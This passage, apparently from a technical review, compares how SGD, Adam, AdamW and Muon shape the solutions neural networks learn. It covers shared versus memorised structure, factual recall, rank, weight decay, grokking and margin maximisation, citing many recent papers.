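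Step length alone does not explain Muon's behaviour. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), gradient descent rescaled to take steps of the same length as Muon's did not reproduce Muon's solutions. An AI system wrote all but one section of the paper.

### Shared structure or separate memories

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether these linear results also hold for a convolutional network. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit, so the network could learn to use the shape, the pixel or both. To see which it used, the researchers tested it on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

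The network trained with SGD relied on the shape alone for longer than the one trained with Muon. By the end, the SGD network followed the shape more often than the pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite. A longer SGD run of 100 passes through the data gave the same result. A simple classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could recover both shape and pixel from either network, so both networks contained the two features but relied on them to different degrees.

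Earlier papers had argued that SGD's preference for simple features makes it more vulnerable to misleading shortcuts like the pixel. In this experiment, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the training pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. This fits the linear theory, in which gradient descent concentrates on whichever feature is stronger. However, the comparison uses each network's best accuracy during training, so the networks may have had different losses.

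The *routing task* removes that problem, because both optimizers reach essentially zero training loss. It has seven input domains and seven output domains, which could be text, images, sound and so on. The network must map each of the numbers 1 to 4 to a fixed output vector. Each input domain represents the four numbers with its own set of vectors and has its own linear encoder, and each output domain has its own linear decoder. All domains share one hidden layer, a 64 × 64 matrix. During training, input domain j appears only with output domains j and j + 1, and input domain 7 appears with output domains 7 and 1, so the network is trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

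Two kinds of solution fit the 14 training pairs perfectly, so they have the same training loss. In one, all the encoders translate their numbers into a common code that every decoder reads, so the hidden layer needs only four directions. In the other, each input domain uses four directions of its own, and a decoder learns to read only the domains it was paired with in training. This requires up to 28 directions, which fit easily into the 64 available. Only the common code works on the other 35 pairs.

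The network trained with SGD learned the common code. It gave the right output for every pair, and its hidden matrix had a rank of about four. The network trained with spectral descent memorized the training pairs but failed on the unseen ones, and its hidden matrix had a much higher effective rank. The training loss had already converged, so more training on the same pairs would not have helped.

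Growth rates again explain this. Under gradient descent, a direction that many domain pairs share grows faster than one that serves a single pair, because it receives gradient from all the pairs that share it. Early growth is exponential, so the shared directions become much larger and fit the data before the single-pair directions have grown. Spectral descent removes this advantage by giving both the same step size, so the outcome depends on other conditions, such as the random starting weights.

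This is strong evidence that the optimizer can determine which mechanism a network learns, even when the loss is the same, but the setting is narrow. The network is linear, and the experiment used spectral descent instead of the full Muon algorithm.

### Attention heads

Dragutinović and colleagues also studied a simplified transformer layer with linear attention. Each prompt contained inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. They proved that gradient descent from tiny weights learns the attention heads one at a time, while spectral descent learns them all together at the same rate. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed only two directions, gradient descent activated no more heads than the task required, but spectral descent activated all 20. The proof assumes that the weights start out lined up with the directions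 of the data, but the heads still grew together in simulations without this assumption.

In a second experiment, a small two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The researchers then tested it on unseen steps of −2. The model trained with SGD predicted these sequences almost as well as those with steps of 2. The model trained with Muon did poorly, and those trained with Adam and AdamW also seemed to miss the shared pattern. The SGD model relied mostly on one attention head, while the Muon model used its two heads more equally.

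The order of learning seems to matter here. Forcing AdamW to activate the weights one head at a time improved the model's performance on the unseen step, although success varied a lot with the learning rate. Showing Muon the different step sizes in stages did not help.

But SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared loss with cross-entropy, added layer normalization or feed-forward layers, or reduced the rank of the heads from 12 to 8 or 4. Language models normally use cross-entropy, layer normalization and feed-forward layers, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that SGD would find more shared structure than Muon in a language model.

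### What equal growth is good for

Learning the weak directions early is an advantage if they carry information that the model needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in factual recall in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. A weight matrix can store a fact by linking a vector that represents the question to one that represents the answer. If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, each fact has its own direction in the gradient, and common facts produce larger singular values than rare ones. Muon removes this difference. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer model with many facts, gradient descent can learn some facts almost perfectly while the correct answers for others still have a probability close to zero. Muon learns every fact nearly as well as the best-learned one. Adam can behave either way, depending on the vectors that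 represent the facts.

They also trained a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and Muon all learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly. On the rare ones, Muon did much better than Adam, and Adam did better than SGD.

The benefit depended on which matrices Muon trained. The researchers trained the remaining matrices with Adam and measured the benefit on ordinary web text after 10,000 steps.

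| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.92 |
| Attention queries and keys | 3.89 |
| Attention values and outputs, feed-forward layers | 3.59 |
| All of the above | 3.57 |

Earlier work had located stored facts mainly in the value, output and feed-forward matrices, so the pattern supports the explanation based on memory. But these comparisons use the same number of training steps for each optimizer, and Muon's loss is clearly lower by then, so some of its advantage on rare facts may come from being further along in training.

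Gradient descent can also learn the parts of a single fact at different speeds when one part is rarer. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, consider facts such as "the capital of France is Paris", where the model has to combine a subject (France) with a relation (capital). All facts are equally common, but there are more subjects than relations, so each subject appears less often than each relation. In their simplified attention model, gradient descent learns relations first, and subjects take roughly √(S/R) times as long, where S and R are the numbers of subjects and relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, they measured a factor of about 2 under gradient descent and close to 1 under spectral descent.

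These results are compatible with those from the routing task, as Li and colleagues point out. Their model recalls facts from the same distribution it trained on, and it needs both subject and relation for every answer. The routing task tests combinations that never occurred in training, and a network does better on those if it learns the shared part first and then stops.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the optimizers on more practical measures. They trained two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and two language models of 124 and 354 million weights. They gave each optimizer the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately. They tested the models on damaged inputs, such as blurred images and text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models,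 although SGD was slightly better on two of the four kinds of image damage in the convolutional network. Muon's image features also worked as well as or better than the others' on four new classification tasks. Its language models remained better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, even though all the fine-tuning used Adam.

Inside the transformers, Muon spread the representations over more directions. Averaged over layers, the effective rank was 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam in the smaller language model. In the vision transformer, it was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. In the vision transformer's last layer, the average gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD.

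Ruan and colleagues also prove a result that compares optimizers at the same loss, which the experiments do not do. They analyze a linear classifier whose classes form groups, as dog breeds do. Each input has a part of strength a that identifies its group and a part of strength b ≥ a that identifies its class. The classifier can lower its loss by separating groups or by separating classes within a group. The ratio of group separation to class separation is √(a²n + b²)/b for Muon and 1 + an/b for sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, where n is the number of classes per group. For a = b and n = 9, that is 3.2 for Muon and 10 for sign descent. At the same loss, Muon's more even split gives it a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than sign descent when there are many groups and classes. Muon also beats gradient descent in both respects until the loss becomes extremely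 small.

Representations of rare tokens show a similar difference in rank. In transformers that differ only in the width of their feed-forward layers, one measure of this rank grows as the width to the power 0.44 under AdamW and 1.02 under Muon. Doubling the width multiplies the rank by about 1.4 with AdamW and 2.0 with Muon, so much of the added width goes unused for rare tokens under AdamW. Faster learning can't fully explain such differences, because AdamW can match the loss of Dion, a low-rank relative of Muon, and still produce representations with a very different spread of singular values.

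But a higher rank doesn't always help. Beneventano and colleagues found that Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW in a small language model but did worse in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon did better in a larger vision transformer trained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't depend only on whether the model learns from language or images. Beneventano and colleagues suggest that equal steps help when a task needs many directions and can be unnecessary or harmful when it needs few.

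### When Muon behaves like gradient descent

The calculation for spectral descent used the exact gradient, but in practice Muon uses minibatch gradients, which are noisy. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) argues that this noise partly restores the order in which gradient descent learns directions. For a single direction, Muon's step depends only on the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true gradients in two directions are 3 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it almost never changes the sign, so Muon takes full steps in both directions. If the standard deviation is 10, the noise often reverses the sign, and many steps cancel out. The average step is then 0.24 of a full step in the first direction and 0.08 in the second, a ratio of about 3 to 1, as under gradient descent.

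For the two-layer network with strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive the average growth rate √s(σ − s), up to a change of time scale. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones, but the factor √s slows growth from small values less than the factor s does under gradient descent. In the example with targets 3 and 1, the weak direction has reached about 24% of its target when the strong one is halfway, compared with 1.4% under gradient descent and 100% under noiseless spectral descent. More layers widen the gap between strong and weak directions, and in the limit of infinite depth the equation becomes the one for gradient descent on a two-layer network.

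In the matrix-factorization experiment, small batches produced a clearer sequence than the theory predicts. The noise in the theory is the same in every direction, unlike the noise from real minibatches. The evidence from larger models is mixed. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks, and the effective rank of the combined query and key weights rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% if the learning rate rose with the batch size. All the language models saw the same amount of text, so larger batches also meant fewer steps, which could account for part of this small effect.

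In the routing task, Dragutinović and colleagues trained with spectral descent on noisy batches of only 14 examples, one for each permitted pair of domains, and the network still memorized the pairs. Small batches can restore a preference for strong directions, but they don't guarantee that the network learns shared structure.

Muon departs from the ideal in a second way because it only approximates the singular value decomposition. The standard version divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times. The constant prevents division by zero and normally has no visible effect. But if the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, the division no longer brings it up to a standard length. For inputs this small, each application of the polynomial simply multiplies by about 3.4. The result is proportional to the gradient, so Muon takes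 gradient-descent steps.

For linear classifiers on separable data, *From Spectral to Frobenius* proves that this version of Muon eventually reaches the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent if the steps are small enough. Exact orthogonalization would instead favor the spectral margin. Slowly increasing the number of polynomial steps during training can restore that preference, at least for a simpler polynomial than the standard one. The proof uses the full training set at each step, so the gradient can shrink to zero. A language model trained on minibatches is unlikely to reach that point because its loss and minibatch gradients stay well above zero.

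Even with larger gradients, the standard polynomial makes the singular values only roughly equal. In one example from the same paper, the gradient is twice as large in one direction as in the other. With the constant removed, after five rounds of the polynomial, the step in the stronger direction is between 56% and 75% of the step in the weaker one.

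## What weight decay removes

The optimizers described so far change the weights only through gradients. *Weight decay* also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under SGD, the update becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg,

where λ sets the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient loses 1% of its size per step and halves in about 70 steps. Anything that the gradients don't keep renewing fades away, including the random weights at the start of training.

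### A fading sum of gradients

Let W(T) be a weight matrix after T steps and G(T) its gradient there. Applying the update n times gives

W(T) = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ W(T − n) − η[G(T − 1) + (1 − ηλ)G(T − 2) + … + (1 − ηλ)ⁿ⁻¹G(T − n)].

The matrix is therefore a faded copy of an older one plus a weighted sum of the last n gradients.

For a single training example, the gradient of a fully connected layer's weight matrix W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank at most one. The column holds the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs, and the row is the layer's input. The gradient for a minibatch of B examples is the average of B such matrices and has rank at most B, so the sum of n minibatch gradients has rank at most nB. Once weight decay has shrunk the contribution of the weights from n steps earlier to nearly zero, W is close to a matrix of that rank. *Characterizing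 the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) proves this for many architectures and any data, provided that the size of W settles during training.

The bound restricts a layer only if nB is smaller than the number of units in the layer. With a batch size of 1, ηλ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 1%, solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.01 gives a limit of about 460. This rules out most directions in a layer with 4,096 units, but none in a layer with 256. A batch size of 9 raises the limit to about 4,100, which rules out none in the larger layer either.

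The bound on rank is far too loose to be useful for language models. A decay of 0.1 is common, and with a step size of 0.0003, about 150,000 past gradients still contribute to the weights. Each position in the text also gives the layer a separate input, so one example can add hundreds or thousands to the rank. Galanti and colleagues checked their bound on layers 10,000 units wide, with a batch size of 6 and strong decay. The bound there is about 7,100 at a tolerance of 30%, and about 20,000, twice the width, at 1%.

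The bound is loose, but measured ranks change in the direction it predicts. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10. Its average rank fell with stronger decay, larger steps or smaller batches. Without decay, batch size made little difference. However, each run lasted 500 passes through the data, so smaller batches also meant more steps and more total shrinking.

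Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, make a stronger assumption and reach a stronger conclusion. They study a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss and assume that, at the end of training, the gradient including the decay term is zero on every possible minibatch. Swapping one example for another then leaves the batch gradient unchanged, so every example must have the same gradient. That gradient has rank one and balances the decay, so the first-layer matrix also has rank one. If the batch gradients are small but not zero, the matrix is close to rank one.

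If it held exactly, this assumption would rule out almost any useful network. Each row of an example's gradient is a multiple of that example's input, so the gradients can be equal only if all the inputs are parallel or all the gradients are zero. If the gradients are all zero, weight decay has shrunk the matrix to zero.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the rank became very low only under strong decay. They measured the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. On California house prices, the matrix kept almost full rank with decay up to 0.01, but its stable rank came close to 1 at 0.1. On MNIST, the stable rank fell from about 600 to about 1 as the decay rose from 0.00001 to 1. Batch size had little effect.

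Both papers conclude that weight decay is necessary for low rank in their settings, although gradient descent from tiny initial weights can produce low rank without it. On the house-price data, stronger decay also raised the training error, so Chen and colleagues were not comparing networks with the same training loss. They found a smaller gap between training and test error under strong decay, but a network that fits the training data badly can have a small gap and still predict poorly.

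### Decay on two multiplied matrices

Decay has a more specific effect on query and key weights, which influence attention scores only through their product. Suppose one direction of the product has singular value s = ab, where a and b are the contributions of the two matrices. Under SGD, decay is equivalent to a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²). Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab, this penalty is at least λs, with equality when a = b. The smallest possible total penalty across all directions is therefore λ times the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

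For a single matrix, the penalty is (λ/2)s² in each direction. Its slope is λs, which vanishes as s approaches zero, so it hardly pushes on small singular values. The slope of λs is always λ, which is enough to remove a weak direction completely. If the error in a direction with target σ is ½(σ − s)², a single matrix settles at σ/(1 + λ). A product settles at σ − λ, or at zero if σ is smaller than λ. With λ = 1 and the targets from the two-layer example, the results are:

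| Target | Single matrix | Product of two matrices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that the two penalties have matching local minima for any differentiable loss. The effect starts long before training reaches a minimum. With very small steps, the loss changes a² and b² at the same rate, so only decay affects their difference, which shrinks as exp(−2λt). Once a and b are equal, the penalty on the two matrices is a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. The nuclear norm follows directly from the algebra here, although it failed as a general description of gradient descent without decay.

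Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million weights using AdamW and varied the decay in the attention layers separately. Stronger decay greatly reduced the rank of the products of attention weight matrices, and even the usual value of 0.1 reduced it noticeably. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, barely changed. With the feed-forward decay fixed at 0.1, test perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25, each with a standard error of about 0.03. This is good evidence that decay can change the internal structure of attention at nearly the same loss.

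In the released weights of LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, matching query and key directions had nearly equal sizes, as the theory predicts. This shows that the nuclear-norm description applies to the model, but it doesn't measure how much rank the decay removed.

### Decay inside and outside Adam

Under SGD, shrinking the weights is the same as adding (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, because the gradient of the penalty is λw. With Adam the two differ. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam adds λw to the gradient and then divides the sum by √v̂. AdamW leaves λw out of the gradient and shrinks the weights separately.

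Suppose two weights equal 1. The first weight's gradient alternates between +10 and −10, and the second's between +0.1 and −0.1. With λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient. Adam divides that 0.01 by about 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so it shrinks the second weight a hundred times as fast. A penalty inside Adam therefore removes weights with small gradients first, whereas AdamW shrinks both weights at the same rate.

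This can determine how many neurons a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 using Adam with the penalty inside. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused. They also trained a version in which they rescaled the gradients to the same length for every neuron in that layer. Both versions learned the same Fourier algorithm, and their training losses stayed within a few percent of each other.

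| | Ordinary gradients | Equalized gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number of neurons | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removable with test accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

The effective number of neurons is how many equally strong neurons would give the same spread of outgoing weights. A new network needed 1,410 passes to learn subtraction, so only the network with spare neurons benefited from having learned addition.

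Two further experiments showed that the balance between gradient and decay was the cause. Rescaling only the decay for each neuron also brought almost the whole layer into use. Equalizing the gradients without changing each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay left the computation concentrated in fewer neurons. In a language model with 30 million weights, 24% of feed-forward units were nearly unused when the penalty was applied inside Adam, compared with 0.9% under AdamW.

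AdamW instead tends to limit the largest weight. The reason is visible in sign descent, where each step adds at most η to the size of a weight, while decay removes ηλ|w|. The two amounts are equal at |w| = 1/λ, so no weight can grow past that size. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in magnitude. The theorem requires β₁ ≤ β₂ and step sizes that never increase but have an infinite sum.

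In the two-weight example, λ = 0.5 caps both weights at 2, which still allows zero loss. Sign descent with decay and suitably shrinking steps ends at (5/3, 5/3) from any starting point, because each sign step changes both weights equally and decay removes the difference between them. Without decay, any initial difference would remain. An explicit penalty of any strength would instead leave some training error.

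The cap probably has little direct effect in most language models. With λ = 0.1 it is 10, far above the size of typical weights. Noisy gradients also push each weight back and forth, which keeps it well below the cap. In Xie and Li's experiments with a small transformer, the cap held for several settings but failed with the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. It failed because β₂ was too close to 1 for the step size and decay they used.

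### Grokking

When a network groks modular addition, it first memorizes the answers and then, after a delay, jumps to computing them with the Fourier algorithm. This is the clearest known example of a network changing its mechanism while its training loss stays nearly constant.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats memorization and generalization as competing *circuits*, parts of the network that each turn inputs into scores. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. If the general circuit is more efficient, the network can rely more on it and less on the memorizing circuit, reducing the weight norm without changing the answers on the training data. Weight decay favours this shift. Generalization is delayed because the network learns the memorizing circuit faster.

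Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, but the Fourier algorithm can handle new examples without larger weights. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, with networks that used the Fourier algorithm. The theory therefore predicts that memorizing is more efficient below a critical dataset size.

They tested this by further training networks that had learned addition modulo 113 from all the pairs, this time on only some of those pairs. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from perfect to near zero. As the theory predicts, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. This *ungrokking* is strong evidence for the theory, because the networks already answered every pair in the subset correctly and still lost the general solution.

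Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* why the change can be late and sudden. Suppose the starting weights are α times their usual size, with α large. Small changes in the direction of the weights are then enough to fit the training data, so the network keeps nearly the same features it started with. Meanwhile, decay shrinks the weights roughly like α exp(−λt). They lose their extra size at about t = (log α)/λ, so halving λ doubles the delay. The network then has to change its features to keep fitting the data, and it moves towards a larger margin. Lyu and colleagues prove that this transition is sharp for smooth homogeneous networks.

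A larger margin doesn't guarantee better predictions. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the early solution generalizes perfectly and the later one does not, so test accuracy suddenly drops during training, which they call *misgrokking*. Too much decay can also prevent learning. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that networks of 12,000 weights trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without decay, 90% with a decay of 0.1 and none with a decay of 1.

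Those 20% are a problem for any theory in which decay is essential. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports no grokking without decay in a transformer. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many such failures to rounding errors. The scores keep growing after the network fits the data, and the right answer's score can end up about 17 above the others. Standard 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the other scores' contribution to the loss to zero, so the gradient for the right answer vanishes and learning stalls. When the exponential in the loss was replaced with a function that grows more slowly, grokking occurred without decay, even though the weight norm increased substantially.

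Decay can therefore help both by preventing these rounding errors and by favouring efficient circuits. Prieto and colleagues showed that the weight norm doesn't have to fall, but this doesn't refute the efficiency theory, because efficiency, like the margin, is measured by scores relative to the size of the weights, and gradient descent can enlarge the margin while the weights grow. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without decay, and suggest that this implicit bias may explain those cases.

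The optimizer also affects when grokking happens. In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) trained transformers on modular arithmetic and parity tasks, using Muon and AdamW with the same weight decay strength. Validation accuracy reached 95% after an average of 103 passes through the training data with Muon and 153 with AdamW. This speedup is not evidence that Muon produces a different mechanism. In Sager and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, networks trained with Muon and with Adam both learned the Fourier algorithm and concentrated it in part of the layer.

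### Is decay part of the objective?

With SGD, adding an L2 penalty to the loss and shrinking the weights at each step produce the same sequence of weights, so no experiment can settle whether decay belongs to the objective or to the optimizer. If the objective includes the penalty, grokking lowers the objective, so it is not surprising that the network keeps changing after it fits the data. If the objective is only the training error, the memorizing and general solutions score nearly the same, and decay helps determine which one the network reaches.

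AdamW's weight decay is easier to classify as part of the optimizer, because it is never added to the gradient. Xie and Li call its effect implicit regularization for this reason, although their theorem also means the result can be described as minimizing the loss with a limit on the size of the weights.

Even an explicit penalty can have effects that aren't obvious from its formula. The penalty on query and key weights contains only their squares, but it favours a low-rank product because the architecture multiplies the two matrices.

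If the loss measures only error on the training data, weight decay counts as part of the optimizer. But results that depend on decay don't show that the choice between SGD, Adam and Muon matters by itself. A fair comparison of those update rules also has to match the effect of decay. Using the same λ isn't enough, as the two versions of Adam show.

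## How Adam's near-equal steps change the solution

Adam divides each weight's average gradient, m̂, by the gradient's recent typical size, √v̂. When gradients are steady, this makes the steps nearly equal in size across weights, which is why sign descent can stand in for Adam in proofs. Without ε, Adam's first step is exactly a sign descent step, because m̂ equals the gradient and v̂ equals its square. How closely later steps match sign descent depends on the gradients.

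### Where sign descent stops describing Adam

Suppose a weight's gradient averages 1, with minibatch noise of standard deviation 10. Then m̂ averages about 1, but v̂, the average of the squared gradients, is about 101, so the weight moves by only about 0.1η per step on average. With an average gradient of 3 and the same noise, it moves by about 0.29η. Strong noise therefore makes Adam's average steps nearly proportional to the average gradients, much as it does for Muon.

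The constant ε has a similar effect on tiny gradients. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) approximates Adam's step as ηg/(|g| + ε). The step is about 0.99η when the gradient is 100 times ε, but about 0.01η when it is a hundredth of ε.

The two averages also cover different periods. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m̂ reflects roughly the last 10 steps and v̂ the last 1,000. After many steps of near-zero gradients, a large gradient moves a weight by about 3.2η, because v̂ has hardly begun to rise. If gradients shrink quickly, v̂ stays too large and the steps become too small.

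*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) measures how well sign descent replaces Adam in a language model with 160 million weights. It uses *Signum*, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients. Tuned Signum closed 96% of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam, but Adam matched Signum's performance with three quarters of the training budget. Sign descent thus accounts for most of Adam's advantage in loss in this model, although two optimizers can reach similar losses with different solutions.

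### The margin set by the largest weight

Suppose a classifier is trained with the logistic loss on a single "yes" example, (2, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1) and Adam moves them along (1, 1), as in the two-weight example with squared loss.

| | Direction | Score at Euclidean length 1 | Score with largest weight 1 | Answer on (2, −3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
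| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | yes |
| Adam, without ε | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | no |

Each direction has the larger margin under the norm used to define it. If Adam starts from (3, 0) instead, the weights continue to differ by 3, but both grow without bound, so their direction still approaches (1, 1).

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that full-batch Adam reaches the largest possible margin by this second measure on any separable dataset, under a few conditions. They leave out ε, require β₁ ≤ β₂, and assume that no weight starts with a zero gradient. The step sizes must shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The idea is easiest to see with the exponential loss L, the sum of exp(−sᵢ) over the scores sᵢ:

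1. As the steps shrink, the gradient changes little over the period that Adam averages. So m̂ approaches g and √v̂ approaches |g|, and Adam moves almost like sign descent.
2. Let γ be the largest smallest score possible with no weight above 1 in size. Moving along the weights that achieve γ would lower L at a rate of at least γL. Sign descent lowers L at least as fast as any other direction with this cap on the weights, so each step reduces log L by about ηγ or more.
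3. The smallest score is at least −log L, so it grows by at least about ηγ per step.
4. The largest weight grows by at most about η per step. Single steps can reach about 7.3η with the usual settings, but the excess doesn't accumulate.
5. The smallest score divided by the largest weight therefore approaches γ, which it can't exceed.

If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the gap to the best margin closes at least as fast as t^(−1/4), compared with roughly 1/log t for gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers for a million steps on 50 random examples with 50 inputs each. Adam approached the largest-weight margin both with ε = 10⁻⁸ and without ε.

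### How ε reverses the theorem

Bohan Wang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2021 and 2022, that Adam maximizes the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does. They kept ε in the update. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero and eventually become much smaller than any fixed ε, so dividing by √v̂ + ε amounts to dividing every gradient by the same number.

Both theorems are correct, but the second can take extremely long to matter. In the example with the point (2, 1), with Adam's averages switched off, η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the example's pull falls to the size of ε after about 6,000 steps, when both weights are about 6. Later steps point increasingly along (2, 1), but they keep shrinking and have to outweigh the earlier growth along (1, 1), so turning the weights halfway from (1, 1) to (2, 1) takes about 80 billion steps.

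Fan and Szepesvári prove that this separation is general for linear classifiers whose two best margins require different directions. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the number of steps before Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent grows like the square of log(1/ε). The number needed to reach a given Euclidean margin above that of the largest-weight solutions grows like a power of 1/ε. In experiments with ε = 10⁻¹¹, Adam's updates were within about 6% of gradient descent's when about 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained. When the classifier finally changes direction, long after it has fitted every training example, its accuracy on new data can rise or fall.

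### Step sizes and batches change the margin too

In a network with L layers and no biases, scores grow like the L-th power of the weights, so the same steps can shrink the gradients much faster than in a linear classifier. Adam divides each step by √v̂, which can fall by at most about 0.05% per step when β₂ = 0.999. If the gradients fall faster than that, Adam's steps shrink until the loss also falls by about 0.05% per step.

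*Watch Your Step* shows how this delay affects the solution when the step size is constant and the network has more than two layers. Gradients from late in training add too little to change the relative sizes of v̂ across the weights, so Adam then acts like gradient descent with a separate, fixed multiplier for each weight. The earlier gradients of that run determine the multipliers. The result satisfies the KKT conditions for a weighted Euclidean margin, but the weighting differs from run to run. For a simple network with one unit per layer, the paper proves that no fixed measure of size, apart from a constant, can describe all the end points. Changing only the starting weights can change the final direction.

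In a network with L layers, the largest-weight margin returns if the step size falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), or about t^(−0.67) for three layers. In an experiment with a three-layer ReLU network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, steps shrinking as t^(−0.7) gave the largest such margin. Constant steps gave a small margin that fell during training.

Minibatches also affect v̂ because minibatch Adam squares each batch's gradient before averaging, while full-batch Adam averages the gradients of all examples and then squares the result. Suppose two examples have gradients (1, 1) and (2, −2). Their average is (1.5, −0.5), and full-batch Adam moves both weights equally far. With one example at a time, the squares are (1, 1) and (4, 4), so v̂ is the same for both weights. Dividing by √v̂ then preserves the average gradient's 3-to-1 ratio, and over a pass through the data Adam moves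 roughly in the direction that gradient descent would take.

Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, prove that Adam with one example per step reaches the maximum Euclidean margin when all entries of an example have the same size, assuming that the loss goes to zero and the step sizes shrink suitably. The same method reached the largest-weight margin on another constructed dataset, and neither of the two margins on random data. When Baek and colleagues raised the batch size from 1 to all 10 random examples, the final direction moved towards the largest-weight solution.

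Signum keeps the largest-weight margin at every batch size if its averaging factor β is close enough to 1. It averages gradients over many batches before taking the sign, so the average stays close to the full gradient. Smaller batches require a β closer to 1.

| Version of Adam | Margin it favours on separable data |
| --- | --- |
| Full batch, no ε, linear model, shrinking steps | largest-weight |
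| Full batch, fixed ε, linear model, endless training | Euclidean |
| One example per step, no ε, linear model | depends on the data |
| Full batch, no ε, more than two layers, constant steps | weighted Euclidean, different for each run |

Adam's implicit bias therefore depends on the batch size, the step-size schedule, the model, the data and the length of training. For full-batch linear classifiers trained for realistic times, the largest-weight margin is the better description, even with a positive ε. That result does not justify the same conclusion about a deep network trained on small batches.

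*Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) found that well-tuned SGD with momentum performs similarly to Adam in language modelling when batches are small. Baek and colleagues suggest this may be because small batches remove Adam's equalizing effect. Their theorems cover only linear classifiers on separable data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis for language models.

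### A bent boundary and a straight one

You can't tell from a margin which features a network uses. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with three round clusters of points in a plane. In one version, a "no" cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and two "yes" clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The horizontal coordinate separates most points, but the best boundary bends around the "no" cluster, so it also uses the vertical coordinate.

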